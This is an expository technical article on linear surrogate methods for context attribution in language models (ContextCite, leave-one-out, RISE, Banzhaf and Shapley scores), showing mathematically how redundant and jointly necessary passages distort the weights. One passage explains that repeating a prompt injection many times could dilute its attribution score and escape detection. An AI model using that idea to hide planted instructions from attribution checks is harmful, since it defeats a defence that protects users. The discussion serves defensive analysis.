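# Redundant and jointly necessary passages in linear context attribution for language models

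## How a linear surrogate assigns scores to passages

Context attribution means finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to a particular answer. It comes up most often with systems that retrieve documents and add them to the prompt. A user who knows which documents the answer depended on can check them, drop the ones that made no difference, or notice that someone has planted an instruction in one of them.

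A common way to score passages is to delete random subsets of them, record how probable the original answer remains after each deletion, and fit a linear model to the results. The model has one weight per passage, which serves as that passage's score. It adds up the passages' contributions as if they were separate, which is not always the case. Two documents may state the same fact, so that either alone would be enough, or an answer may need one fact from each of two documents. In such cases, the meaning of a passage's weight depends on how it was computed.

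Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named the task and introduced the usual form of the method. They look for passages that caused the answer, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly as a result, that sentence should score high even though it does not support the answer. If the model had already learned the fact in training, a sentence stating it may score near zero.

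### The procedure

The first step is to split the context into passages, the units that one keeps or removes. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. ContextCite mostly uses sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on news articles that averaged 32 sentences and on Wikipedia articles from the question-answering set TyDi QA that averaged 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872.

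For a context of d passages, a mask m is a row of d zeros and ones, with 1 for a passage kept and 0 for a passage removed. ContextCite sets each entry by a fair coin toss, so all 2^d masks are equally likely and a typical mask removes about half the context. The program then deletes the passages marked 0 and joins the rest.

Deleting a passage can change the meaning of the text that remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text in which John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "He" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces attributions through long conversations with AI agents, uses ContextCite but keeps the text in place and masks attention so that the model can't read the removed spans.

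For each mask m, the model takes the shortened context, the question and the original answer, and computes the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it, without generating a new answer. The product of these probabilities is p(m), the probability of the original answer under mask m. Attributing a single statement in a longer answer requires multiplying only the probabilities of that statement's tokens, so the same model runs can be reused for every statement.

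ContextCite does not fit p(m) directly, because a probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a linear function does not. It records the logit instead:

f(m) = log [ p(m) / (1 − p(m)) ]

The value function f gives one number for each mask. This number can be a probability, log-probability or logit, and the choice of scale affects how strongly passages appear to interact.

The last step is to fit the linear surrogate, a simple stand-in for the model's behaviour across masks:

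f̂(m) = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_d m_d

ContextCite fits it with LASSO, a form of linear regression that charges a price for large weights. With n masks, LASSO picks the intercept b and the weights w that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ f(mᵢ) − f̂(mᵢ) ]² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second sum sets many small weights to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fix λ at 0.01 and evaluate the method with 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks. They use wⱼ as the score of passage j. On the logit scale, this score is the predicted rise in the log-odds of the answer when passage j is present. The linearity assumption is that this rise is the same whichever other passages are present.

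### Why a few dozen masks can be enough

The main example in *ContextCite* is a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. The context is a Wikipedia article of 98 sentences, and the model is Meta's open model Llama-3-8B. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ possible masks, and the surrogate uses 32 of them.

The answer gives temperatures for McMurdo Station and for the Antarctic Peninsula. In the figure that Cohen-Wang and colleagues print, the two largest weights are 58.1 and 33.9, and they belong to a sentence about temperatures on the Peninsula and a sentence about monthly means at McMurdo. The next weight shown is 3.06, for a sentence on how dry the continent is. (The numbers are large because the probability of a long answer is a product over many tokens, and removing the right sentence can shrink it by many orders of magnitude.)

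When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plot the predicted values against the actual ones, the masks fall into four clusters according to which of the two sentences they keep. Removing both sentences lowers the value by about as much as the two separate removals combined, which is 58.1 + 33.9 = 92.0 by the surrogate's weights. Each sentence supplies its own part of the answer, so it makes sense that the effects add, and one weight per sentence fairly describes what the model did here.

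A surrogate can be fitted with few masks partly because most sentences have little effect on a given statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if its removal changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. For 95 per cent of statements, the count was at most 11 in news summarisation and at most 6 in Natural Questions, a set of search queries answered from Wikipedia. Ordinary least squares could not determine 98 weights from 32 masks, since infinitely many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. LASSO can estimate them if few are far from zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a known result on sparse regression that the number of masks needed grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of passages and k is the number that matter. Doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 raises log d only from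 4.6 to 5.3. The result assumes that a sparse linear function describes f well, so it explains why few masks are enough but is not evidence that f is linear.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with scores from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and the removal of one sentence at a time, on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat them all. One measure was the top-k log-probability drop, the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the k highest-scoring passages together. The researchers also plotted the linear surrogate's predictions for randomly chosen examples and found them broadly accurate. Results were weaker when single words served as passages. The researchers suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

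Surrogates are still commonly fitted with few masks. *Tokengeist* uses 64 masks to fit ContextCite's surrogate to conversations with a median length of 77 sentences, and notes that the regression is underdetermined, so LASSO returns only a handful of non-zero weights.

### Interaction between two passages

Take two passages and hold everything else fixed. Write f(10) for the value when only the first is present, f(01) when only the second is, f(11) for both and f(00) for neither. Their interaction is

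I = f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00)

Grouping the terms gives I = [f(11) − f(01)] − [f(10) − f(00)]. The first bracket is what the first passage adds when the second is already present, and the second bracket is what the first passage adds alone. If the two are equal, I is zero and the passages' effects add, as they roughly do in the Antarctica example. If I is negative, the passages partly replace each other. If I is positive, each passage adds more when the other is present.

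Suppose the four values are f(00) = 0, f(10) = 2, f(01) = 2 and f(11) = 3. Then the interaction I is −1, because either passage adds 2 by itself but only 1 when the other is present. The least-squares linear fit has an intercept of 0.25 and a weight of 1.5 for each passage, so it predicts 0.25, 1.75, 1.75 and 3.25. Every prediction is off by 0.25. With two passages, the least-squares fit always misses all four values by a quarter of the size of I. The weight of 1.5 is the average of 2 and 1, and adding a passage never changes f by that amount.

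Several well-known scores differ in how they strike this compromise.

- The leave-one-out score of a passage is the fall in f when one removes that passage and keeps all the others.
- The Shapley score is the average rise in f when the passage joins those already present, taken over all the orders in which one could add the passages one by one.
- The Banzhaf score is the average rise in f when one adds the passage to a subset of the others, with every subset counting equally.

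In the small example, the leave-one-out score is 1, and the Shapley and Banzhaf scores are both 1.5. With three or more passages, Shapley and Banzhaf scores can also differ from each other. If passages didn't interact, all three scores would be identical, because a passage would add the same amount whichever other passages were present. So if the scores differ, passages interact. The scores also differ in how much computation they take. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out in *AttriBoT* that exact leave-one-out scores take one run of the model per passage plus one for the full context, which would be 99 runs for the Antarctica article.

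ContextCite's weights belong with the Banzhaf scores. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) credits Hammer and Holzman with the proof that an unweighted least-squares fit over all subsets yields them, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020) gives a second proof by setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero. ContextCite's coin tosses make all masks equally likely, so its regression is a sampled version of that fit, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Weighting the masks differently gives different scores. Kernel SHAP, an older method for explaining predictions, obtains Shapley scores by giving a mask that keeps s of the d passages a weight of

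(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s passages out of d. This favours masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried both and found that uniform masks picked out more influential sentences, above all when masks were few.

I is defined the same way in longer contexts, but its value for a pair of passages can change with the other passages present. Averaging it over all subsets of the other passages gives the Banzhaf interaction index. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) shows that this average is the coefficient of mᵢmⱼ in the best least-squares fit that allows products of two passages. A linear surrogate has no such term, and the later methods that include it are based on expansions of f into interactions.

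*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025; published in the Findings of ACL, July 2026) still uses a linear surrogate with an intercept and one weight per passage, but chooses the masks differently. The method maintains a running estimate of the weights and its uncertainty. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights from that estimate, keeps the passages whose drawn weights are positive, queries the model with those passages, and updates the estimate.

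HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one document. With 40 queries on it, removing the top passage chosen by Pan and colleagues' method lowered the log-probability measure by 0.521, while removing ContextCite's top passage lowered it by 0.429. These results are not fully comparable, because their method fitted average log-probabilities and ContextCite fitted logits. Pan and colleagues also concede that the older methods may give more plausible attributions when many queries are allowed.

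They recognise that a linear model could miss passages that work together, but argue that their precision matrix, which stores the certainty of the estimate, captures such dependencies implicitly. This claim seems too strong. Each update records in the matrix which passages appeared together in a query. The observed value of f goes into a separate vector and affects the matrix only by influencing which queries are chosen later. The matrix may contain useful information about passages that can substitute for each other, but the prediction for any mask is still a sum of individual passage weights.

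### Two different faults

Whether a surrogate predicts f well is something one can measure on fresh masks, meaning masks that played no part in the fit. Faithfulness, or R², is the share of the variance of f that the surrogate accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ [ f(m) − f̂(m) ]² / Σ [ f(m) − f̄ ]²

Here f̄ is the mean of f. A perfect surrogate has R² = 1, and one that always predicts the mean has R² = 0. In their paper on *SPEX*, a method that does model interactions, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) estimate R² from 10,000 random masks per example.

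Cohen-Wang and colleagues test the scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation, across fresh masks, between the summed scores of the passages kept and the actual probabilities of the answer. Because only the ranking counts, the LDS is the same for probabilities and logits, and a surrogate can have a high LDS while getting the size of every effect wrong, an error that R² would show. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists the LDS and the top-k drop as the existing tests of whether scores reflect what passages contributed.

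A linear surrogate can fail by predicting f badly. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) argue that surrogates lack formal guarantees of accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact nonlinearly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected trouble when many passages repeat the same information. They advise holding out a few masks, measuring the LDS on them, and using the result to decide whether to trust the scores. This is sound advice for this problem, and it takes only a few more runs of the model.

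Testing a linear surrogate on random masks helps much less when the surrogate predicts tolerably but a reader draws the wrong conclusion from its weights. In the example with values 0, 2, 2 and 3, the linear fit has an R² of 0.95. Yet reading the weight of 1.5 as the loss from removing one passage from the full context overestimates that loss by half, because the true loss is 1. This error is harder to notice in longer contexts. Random masks remove about half the passages, and with 98 passages the chance of drawing the full context is one in 2⁹⁸. The test therefore gives almost no information about small changes to the full prompt, which are often what the user wants to know about.

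### A running example

A small example contains both patterns that cause trouble, redundancy and joint necessity. Suppose someone asks a model where the director of a certain film was born, and three passages in the context matter. Passage B names the director, and passages A and A′, which come from different documents, both state that person's birthplace. To answer from the context, the model needs B and either A or A′. A and A′ are therefore redundant when B is present, while B and a statement of the birthplace are jointly necessary.

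In the idealised case, f is 1 if the context contains B and at least one of A and A′, and 0 otherwise. A real model would give less tidy numbers. It might give the answer some probability even with an empty context, through a guess at the city or information about the director from its training. The idealised case leaves this out, so any oddity in a passage's score must come from how the passages combine.

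| B | A | A′ | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

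## Passages that repeat the same information

Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesized that repeated information would cause problems for the linear surrogate, because the answer would change only if a mask removed every passage containing that information. They report no experiment testing this. For passages that are perfect substitutes, the error is simple to calculate and grows quickly with the number of copies.

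### Perfect duplicates

Suppose k passages state the same fact and any one of them is enough to produce the answer. Let f be 1 if the mask keeps at least one copy and 0 if it removes them all. In the running example, A and A′ behave this way (k = 2) as long as B stays in the context. Passages with no effect on the answer get a weight of zero and do not change the calculation.

With fair coin tosses, the least-squares weight of a passage is the average rise in f when one adds it to a random subset of the others. Adding a copy raises f from 0 to 1 if the subset contains none of the other k − 1 copies. Otherwise it changes nothing. Each of the other copies is missing with probability 1/2, so the weight of every copy is

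w = 2^−(k−1)

R² follows from comparing two variances. Each mask entry has a variance of 1/4 and the entries are independent, so the surrogate's predictions have a variance of kw²/4, or k/4^k. The value f equals 0 with probability 2^−k, so its variance is 2^−k(1 − 2^−k). Dividing the first by the second gives

R² = k / (2^k − 1)

| Copies (k) | Weight of each copy | Sum of the weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
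| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For two copies, the fitted surrogate has an intercept of 0.25. It predicts 1.25 when both copies are present, 0.75 when one is and 0.25 when neither is, while the true values are 1, 1 and 0. A reader who takes the weights literally would expect removing one copy to take away half the support for the answer, but the support doesn't change.

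The sum of the weights is also the surrogate's prediction of how far f falls when all the copies disappear. The true fall is always 1. With two copies the prediction is still right, and the two passages share the credit equally. With five, the surrogate predicts a fall of only 0.31, so most of the credit has vanished. A low weight therefore does not show that a passage was unimportant, or even that it belonged to an unimportant group. (Nor does it show that the passage had a duplicate, since k passages that are all needed together get exactly the same weights.)

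On other scales, the weights grow in proportion to the fact's effect. If the Antarctica article had contained five interchangeable versions of the sentence about the Peninsula, each would have had a weight of about 58.1/16, or 3.6. That is barely more than the 3.06 for the sentence on how dry the continent is, which hardly affected the answer.

### The effect of LASSO

When two columns of data are identical, LASSO may keep either one and drop the other. This does not carry over to duplicate passages, because the columns in this regression contain random zeros and ones rather than the text of the passages. Two passages can match word for word while their columns are independent of each other.

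With independent columns and many masks, LASSO in effect solves a separate problem for each passage. If w₀ is the weight without a penalty, it chooses the w that minimises

(1/8)(w − w₀)² + λ|w|

The factor of 1/8 combines the 1/2 in the LASSO formula with the variance of 1/4. For a positive w₀, setting the derivative to zero gives w = w₀ − 4λ, or zero if w₀ is smaller than 4λ. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the implementation in scikit-learn, a standard Python library, where λ goes by the name alpha. At their setting of 0.01, the penalty takes about 0.04 off every weight. (This holds when the masks enter the regression as plain zeros and ones. If a program first rescales the columns to a variance of 1, the penalty takes off 2λ.)

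All the copies start from the same w₀, so their weights shrink by the same amount and reach zero together. If effects are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights of five copies would each drop from 0.0625 to 0.0225, and those of six copies would all drop to zero. Effects on ContextCite's logit scale are usually larger. If the fact raises the log-odds of the answer by 5, the copies keep a small weight until there are eight, when w₀ is 5/128, or 0.039, and their weights reach zero. On that scale, duplication has already removed most of their weight before the penalty matters.

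With only 32 masks, the correlation between two independent columns typically differs from zero by about 0.18. One copy can therefore get a larger weight than another by chance, and a new set of masks may reverse their order. If one of two identical documents ranks first, that does not show that the model relied on it rather than the other.

### Too few masks that remove every copy

The table shows the weights that a regression on all possible masks would find. A regression on a sample of masks can do worse, because f is 1 whenever at least one copy remains, and only the masks that remove all k copies contain any information about the copies.

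One in 2^k masks removes all k copies. With five copies, a sample of 256 masks contains about eight of these. A sample of 32 contains one on average, and 36 per cent of such samples contain none. With ten copies, the rate is one in 1,024, so 78 per cent of samples of 256 masks contain none. When a sample contains none, the copies appear to make no difference, and the regression gives them weights of zero while fitting its data perfectly.

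A single mask that removes every copy doesn't help much either. Suppose a context has 98 passages, five of which are copies. A mask that happens to remove all five also removes about 46 of the other 93. When the answer's probability drops sharply, the regression can't separate the effect of the copies from the effect of those 46. With two such masks, about 23 of the other passages are missing both times. With eight, probably only the copies are missing every time. Getting eight such masks takes about 256 masks in total, the largest number that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried.

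Removing more of the context would make these masks more common. If each passage stayed with probability 0.2, a third of the masks would remove all five copies, and each copy's weight would be 0.41. But few masks would then keep several particular passages at once, which matters when an answer depends on all of them.

The LDS check that Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend has the same limitation. With plenty of masks and nothing else affecting the answer, the LDS would be about 0.82 for two perfect copies and 0.31 for five, and the lower figure would be a clear warning. But a handful of fresh masks may not include one that removes all five copies. Even if one does, the collapse in the answer's probability counts as only one low rank among many, so the LDS can remain high if the surrogate correctly orders the small variations due to other passages. R² would reflect the size of the error, but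 only if the error occurs in the test sample. Someone who already suspects that certain passages are copies can do better by removing exactly those passages and running the model once.

Repeating a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's answer, could also make it harder to detect with attribution scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used their scores to look for injections, and on Llama-3-8B the injected passage ranked first in 90 of 91 successful attacks. These attacks put the instruction in only one place. If an attacker repeated it ten times and any one copy was enough to change the answer, each copy would have 1/512 of the original weight, and only about 3 per cent of samples of 32 masks would include a mask that removes every copy. This calculation assumes that the copies are perfect substitutes, which nobody has shown for real injections.

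### Removing one passage at a time

The leave-one-out score is zero for every duplicate, even when there are only two, because removing either A or A′ leaves the other in place and the answer doesn't change. The linear surrogate at least gives each of the two 0.5.

Repetition affects some of the evidence for linear surrogates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted relevant sentences by removing them one at a time, which would miss a sentence that has a perfect duplicate. Their counts may therefore be too low for articles that repeat information.

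The top-k drop has a similar weakness when k is 1, because a method gets no credit for finding one of two duplicates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is the best possible method on this measure, since it ranks passages by the same quantity being measured. Removing the top three or five passages together is a fairer test, because a method that ranks all the copies highly can then get credit for them.

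Several papers have reduced the computation needed for leave-one-out scores. One shortcut Liu and colleagues use is to score whole paragraphs by removing each in turn, then test single sentences only in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they found a correlation of 0.97 between the two.

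Duplicates would break the relationship between a paragraph's score and the scores of its sentences. If one paragraph states a fact twice, the paragraph has a high score while both sentences score zero. If two paragraphs each state the fact once, both paragraphs score zero, and the method may discard them before it scores any sentence. The extra documents in HotpotQA are distractors that only seem relevant to the question, so a high correlation on that dataset is weak evidence about contexts with many restatements.

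Liaw and colleagues go further and prove a bound on the error of their estimates. Their method can remove a passage partially, so the missing amount of passage i, uᵢ = 1 − mᵢ, can take any value from 0 to 1. In their implementation for language models, raising uᵢ gradually masks the model's attention to the passage. They expand f as a Taylor series around the full context, where every uᵢ is 0. The terms of degree r involve products of r of these amounts, so there are far too many coefficients to compute one by one.

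Liaw and colleagues' algorithm instead measures the coefficients along random directions. Backpropagation gives the derivative of f with respect to every passage at once, and forward differentiation gives the higher derivatives along the chosen direction. The algorithm discards extreme values, averages the remaining results over several directions, and then computes exactly the few scores whose estimates seem least reliable. For an error of size ε, the number of model evaluations grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the number of passages. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run because of the extra derivatives. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

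The error bound depends on a condition called stability. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients of degree r. The function f is stable if, for every B > 0 and every degree r ≥ 1,

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

where α(B) does not depend on r. The bound on the error is ε·α(4), so α(4) has to be finite, and the coefficients have to shrink at least as fast as 1/4^r. The condition limits how sharply f can react when many passages fade at once. It does not require the passages' effects to add up.

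Perfect duplicates can satisfy this condition. A natural way to extend the two-copy case to partial removal is f = 1 − u₁u₂, which falls to 0 only when both copies are gone. Its only interaction is of degree 2, and α(4) = 11.3 is enough to satisfy the inequality. The algorithm's guarantee should then hold, so each copy should score close to zero, which is the correct leave-one-out score. The u₁u₂ term, which expresses the redundancy, adds random noise to both copies' scores and averages out. The method reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores but doesn't make them more informative about duplicates.

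Stability has had little testing on language models. Liaw and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on one prompt with 12 short passages, only one of which was relevant to the question. They computed the relevant passage's score exactly, kept that passage in the prompt, and found that the coefficients for the other 11 shrank over the first four degrees. They describe the experiments as a minimal proof of concept and concede that computing all 12 scores directly might be faster. They also note that stability may not hold if partial removal is implemented differently.

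### An experiment with added repetition

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to attribution scores when a prompt repeats information in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. They argue that common methods give repeated material too much credit, so an instruction stated five times may look about five times as important. This problem is the opposite of the shrinking weights described above.

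Whether repeating a passage inflates its total credit depends on the method. A score based on attention can grow with every copy, since each copy receives some attention. For a linear surrogate fitted to random masks that keep each passage with probability one half, five perfect copies together get 0.31 of the credit a single passage would get. Sengupta and colleagues also argue that methods based on removal inflate duplicates, because each copy is another passage to remove. This cannot be right for leave-one-out scores, because removing any one of several perfect duplicates has no effect.

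Their remedy, called RISE, scores each part of the prompt by the information that it alone provides. The parts can be instructions, retrieved passages, the question, or earlier turns of a conversation. The raw score of part Cᵢ is

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ ; T | all other parts)

Δᵢ is the conditional mutual information between Cᵢ, one part of the prompt, and the model's output T. It measures how much learning Cᵢ reduces uncertainty about the output, given the rest of the prompt. The final score is Δᵢ divided by the sum of these values over all parts, so the scores add up to 1.

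RISE has much the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out. If two parts are identical, neither adds information beyond the other, so both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues prove this and present it as an advantage, but it conflicts with their own illustration, in which two people give the same directions to a café and a good explanation credits the first and gives the second almost nothing. It also conflicts with their requirement that an instruction be equally important however often someone repeats it. Under RISE, an instruction that appears once can have a high score, and adding a copy reduces that score to zero.

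They also claim that adding a redundant part leaves the scores of all original parts unchanged. This fails when the new part is a copy of an original part with a positive score, because the copy reduces the original's score to zero.

Sengupta and colleagues also propose using the same idea to shorten prompts. A program would always keep the most recent parts and add the K older parts that provide the most information beyond those. They expect this to filter out duplicates. But the program compares each older part only with the recent ones, so two identical older passages would get the same high score and could both be selected. To avoid this, it would have to choose the parts one at a time and compare each candidate with those already chosen.

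Sengupta and colleagues mainly tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. They created redundancy by repeating instructions and by adding partial or near-identical copies of retrieved passages. They also paraphrased and reordered parts of the prompt. They compared scores only when the model's output stayed the same, so that a change in the scores could not result from a different answer.

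The main comparison covers RISE, attention, and a perturbation method that removes parts of the prompt. Rank stability is the Spearman correlation between the scores before and after the change, and top-5 overlap is the share of the five highest-scoring parts that stay the same. The duplicate split score is meant to show how far credit spreads over repeated parts, with lower values being better. The paper describes this score in words and gives no formula for it. The results for 20 examples were:

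| Method | Rank stability | Top-5 overlap | Duplicate split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Perturbation | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| RISE | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

RISE did worst on both measures of stability, and attention had the best duplicate split. Sengupta and colleagues nevertheless describe RISE as the method that suppresses redundancy most, and they regard its low rank stability as a side effect of moving credit away from copies. RISE does much better in a breakdown in their appendix. Its duplicate split there is 0.07 under duplication, 0.10 under paraphrasing and 0.06 under reordering, and its rank stability is about 0.7 in all three cases. They do not explain how these figures fit with the 0.50 and 0.31 in the main comparison, so for now neither set is a good basis for choosing a method.

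A further test used 30 examples with overlapping retrieved passages. On a related measure of how far credit spreads over the overlapping text, attention scored 0.84 and RISE 0.014. Sengupta and colleagues also measured how much the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the two highest-scoring parts, and subtracted the fall when they removed the two lowest-scoring parts. The difference averaged 3.79 for RISE and −3.15 for attention, so attention tended to rank the wrong parts highly. The differences varied widely across examples, with a standard deviation of 5.48 for RISE.

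The perturbation method in this test was plain leave-one-out, and its results matched those of RISE in every printed digit, including the standard deviations. The low spread of credit is therefore not evidence that RISE improves on leave-one-out. A method that scores overlapping passages near zero will do well on a measure that penalises giving them credit, whether or not the model needed the information in them.

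In one example from the study, the perturbation method gave 92 per cent of the credit to the question and almost all the rest to one passage. RISE gave the question about zero and spread the credit over the instructions and the three passages. Sengupta and colleagues treat the first result as a failure, because a model needs the question whatever evidence it uses. Their complaint is fair, but ContextCite avoids the problem more simply by never removing the question. A score of zero for the question is hard to reconcile with the definition of RISE, unless the rest of the prompt made clear what the user was asking.

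Sengupta and colleagues did not test a linear surrogate, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the weights calculated for perfect duplicates. One could test those weights directly by inserting one, two, five and ten copies of a needed passage and comparing the fitted weights with 2^−(k−1), where k is the number of copies.

### Near-duplicates

Real passages are rarely perfect substitutes. A model may become more confident when a second document confirms the first, and then each extra copy adds something. Suppose that having at least one of k copies adds a to f, and that every copy present adds a further c. Each copy's weight in the linear surrogate is then

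w = a / 2^(k−1) + c

Suppose there are five copies, with a = 4 and c = 0.5 on the logit scale. The first copy adds a + c = 4.5 and each later copy adds 0.5, so removing all five lowers f by 6.5. The surrogate gives each copy a weight of 0.75, so it predicts a fall of 3.75. Each copy's leave-one-out score is 0.5, and the five scores sum to 2.5.

R² is 0.63 in this example, compared with 0.16 for five perfect copies. The surrogate captures the small extra contributions well because they are additive, and they vary in almost every mask. The large loss from removing every copy occurs in only one mask out of 32. When each copy adds some confidence, the surrogate can therefore look much more accurate while still missing over 40 per cent of the copies' combined effect.

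Copies can also differ in clarity. Suppose A states the birthplace plainly and A′ only implies it, so that f is 1 with A alone, 0.6 with A′ alone, and 1 with both. With B present, the linear weights are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for A′, which is a sensible ranking. The leave-one-out scores are 0.4 and 0, so A′ seems useless even though it supports the answer fairly well without A.

Passages often share one fact and differ in others. If A′ repeats the director's birthplace from another passage but is the only one to give the year of birth, it is redundant for a statement about the birthplace and essential for a statement about the year. Scoring the whole answer at once combines both roles in a single score for A′. ContextCite can reuse the same model runs to score each statement separately, which adds little computation.

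Known copies of a passage can share a single mask entry, so that every mask keeps or removes them together. For perfect duplicates, the group then has a weight of 1 and the linear surrogate is exact. Sengupta and colleagues define a similar group score in their appendix, and this score avoids the zeros that RISE gives to single copies. Finding the groups is difficult. A program can easily match passages with nearly the same wording, but two documents may support the same answer in different words, and whether one can replace the other depends on how the model processes them.

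## Passages that must be combined

Some questions, called multi-hop questions, need facts from more than one passage. In the running example, passage B names the director, and the reader needs that name to know whose birthplace to look for. The director's name is a bridge between the two passages. Other multi-hop questions ask for a comparison, such as which of two writers was born first, and need a fact about each. Both kinds can produce an AND pattern, in which passages support the answer only when all of them are present.

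### The linear fit for jointly necessary passages

Suppose an answer needs k passages, so that f is 1 if the mask keeps all k and 0 otherwise. With fair coin tosses, a passage's least-squares weight is again the average rise in f when one adds it to a random subset of the others. Adding it raises f only if the other k − 1 passages are already there. Each is there with probability 1/2, so

w = 2^−(k−1)

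The variance of the predictions is again k/4^k and that of f is again 2^−k(1 − 2^−k), so

R² = k / (2^k − 1)

Both results are the same as for k perfect duplicates. With duplicates, f is 0 only when all of them are missing. With jointly necessary passages, f is 1 only when all of them are present, so swapping 0 and 1 in both the masks and f turns one case into the other. Because a fair coin toss decides whether each passage is included, the swapped masks are as likely as the originals. Swapping the masks changes the sign of each weight and swapping f changes it back, so the weights stay the same.

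For two passages, the fits are:

| Passages kept | f if either suffices | Prediction | f if both are needed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

Each passage has a weight of 0.5 whether either passage is enough or the answer needs both, and only the intercept differs. Someone who sees two scores of 0.5 therefore cannot tell which case applies. Deleting one passage loses nothing in the first case but removes all the support in the second. LASSO doesn't help, because its penalty reduces the weights by the same amount in both cases.

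The intercept gives some information about the pattern. For any two passages it equals f(00) − I/4, where I is their interaction, so an intercept above the value for an empty context points to redundancy and one below it points to joint necessity. But the shifts from different groups of passages add up, so a redundant pair and a jointly necessary pair with effects of the same size would cancel. Removing one of the two passages from the full context and running the model again is more reliable. In the idealised case, f stays at 1 if the passages are redundant and falls to 0 if they are jointly necessary.

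Small samples cause the same problem here as with duplicates. If an answer needs four passages, only one mask in 16 keeps them all. A sample of 32 masks contains two of these on average, but 13 per cent of samples contain none. In those samples f is always 0, so all four passages get a weight of zero.

### How the keep probability changes the weights

The two patterns get equal weights only because each passage stays with probability 1/2. If each passage stays with probability p, independently of the others, its least-squares weight is the average of f over the masks that keep it minus the average over the masks that remove it. For k redundant passages this gives

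w = (1 − p)^(k−1)

and for k jointly necessary passages it gives

w = p^(k−1)

The table shows the results for a pair.

| Keep probability p | Redundant: weight of each | R² | Necessary: weight of each | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

As p approaches 1, the other passages are almost always present, so the weight approaches the leave-one-out score, which is 0 for a redundant passage and 1 for a necessary one. As p approaches 0, the weight approaches the effect of adding the passage to an empty context. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on how the masks were drawn. A high p is suited to measuring the effect of small deletions from the full prompt, and a low p to finding passages that are sufficient by themselves.

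Fitting the surrogate at two values of p could help distinguish passages that must be combined from redundant ones. A weight that rises with p suggests that the passage needs others, and a weight that falls suggests that others can replace it. This takes more runs of the model, because masks with a high p rarely remove any given passage. With 32 masks and p = 0.9, each passage is missing from about three masks, and about 3 per cent of passages are never missing.

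Related methods draw or weight their masks differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that ContextCite's regression closely matches datamodels, a method for tracing a prediction to training examples, except that datamodels removes a fixed share of the examples each time. LIME, an older method for explaining classifiers, gives more weight to masks that resemble the full input, which moves its coefficients towards leave-one-out scores. ContextCite weights all masks equally because its designers wanted a surrogate that holds for any deletion, including large ones.

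### The running example

In the running example, the answer needs B and at least one of A and A′. With p = 1/2, adding B raises f whenever at least one of A and A′ is present, which happens in three quarters of cases. Adding A raises f only when B is present and A′ is missing, which happens in one quarter. The fitted surrogate is

f̂ = −0.25 + 0.75B + 0.25A + 0.25A′

The linear model's predictions have a variance of (0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25²)/4 = 11/64, while f has a variance of 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64. R² is therefore 11/15, or 0.73. The leave-one-out scores are 1 for B and 0 for both A and A′.

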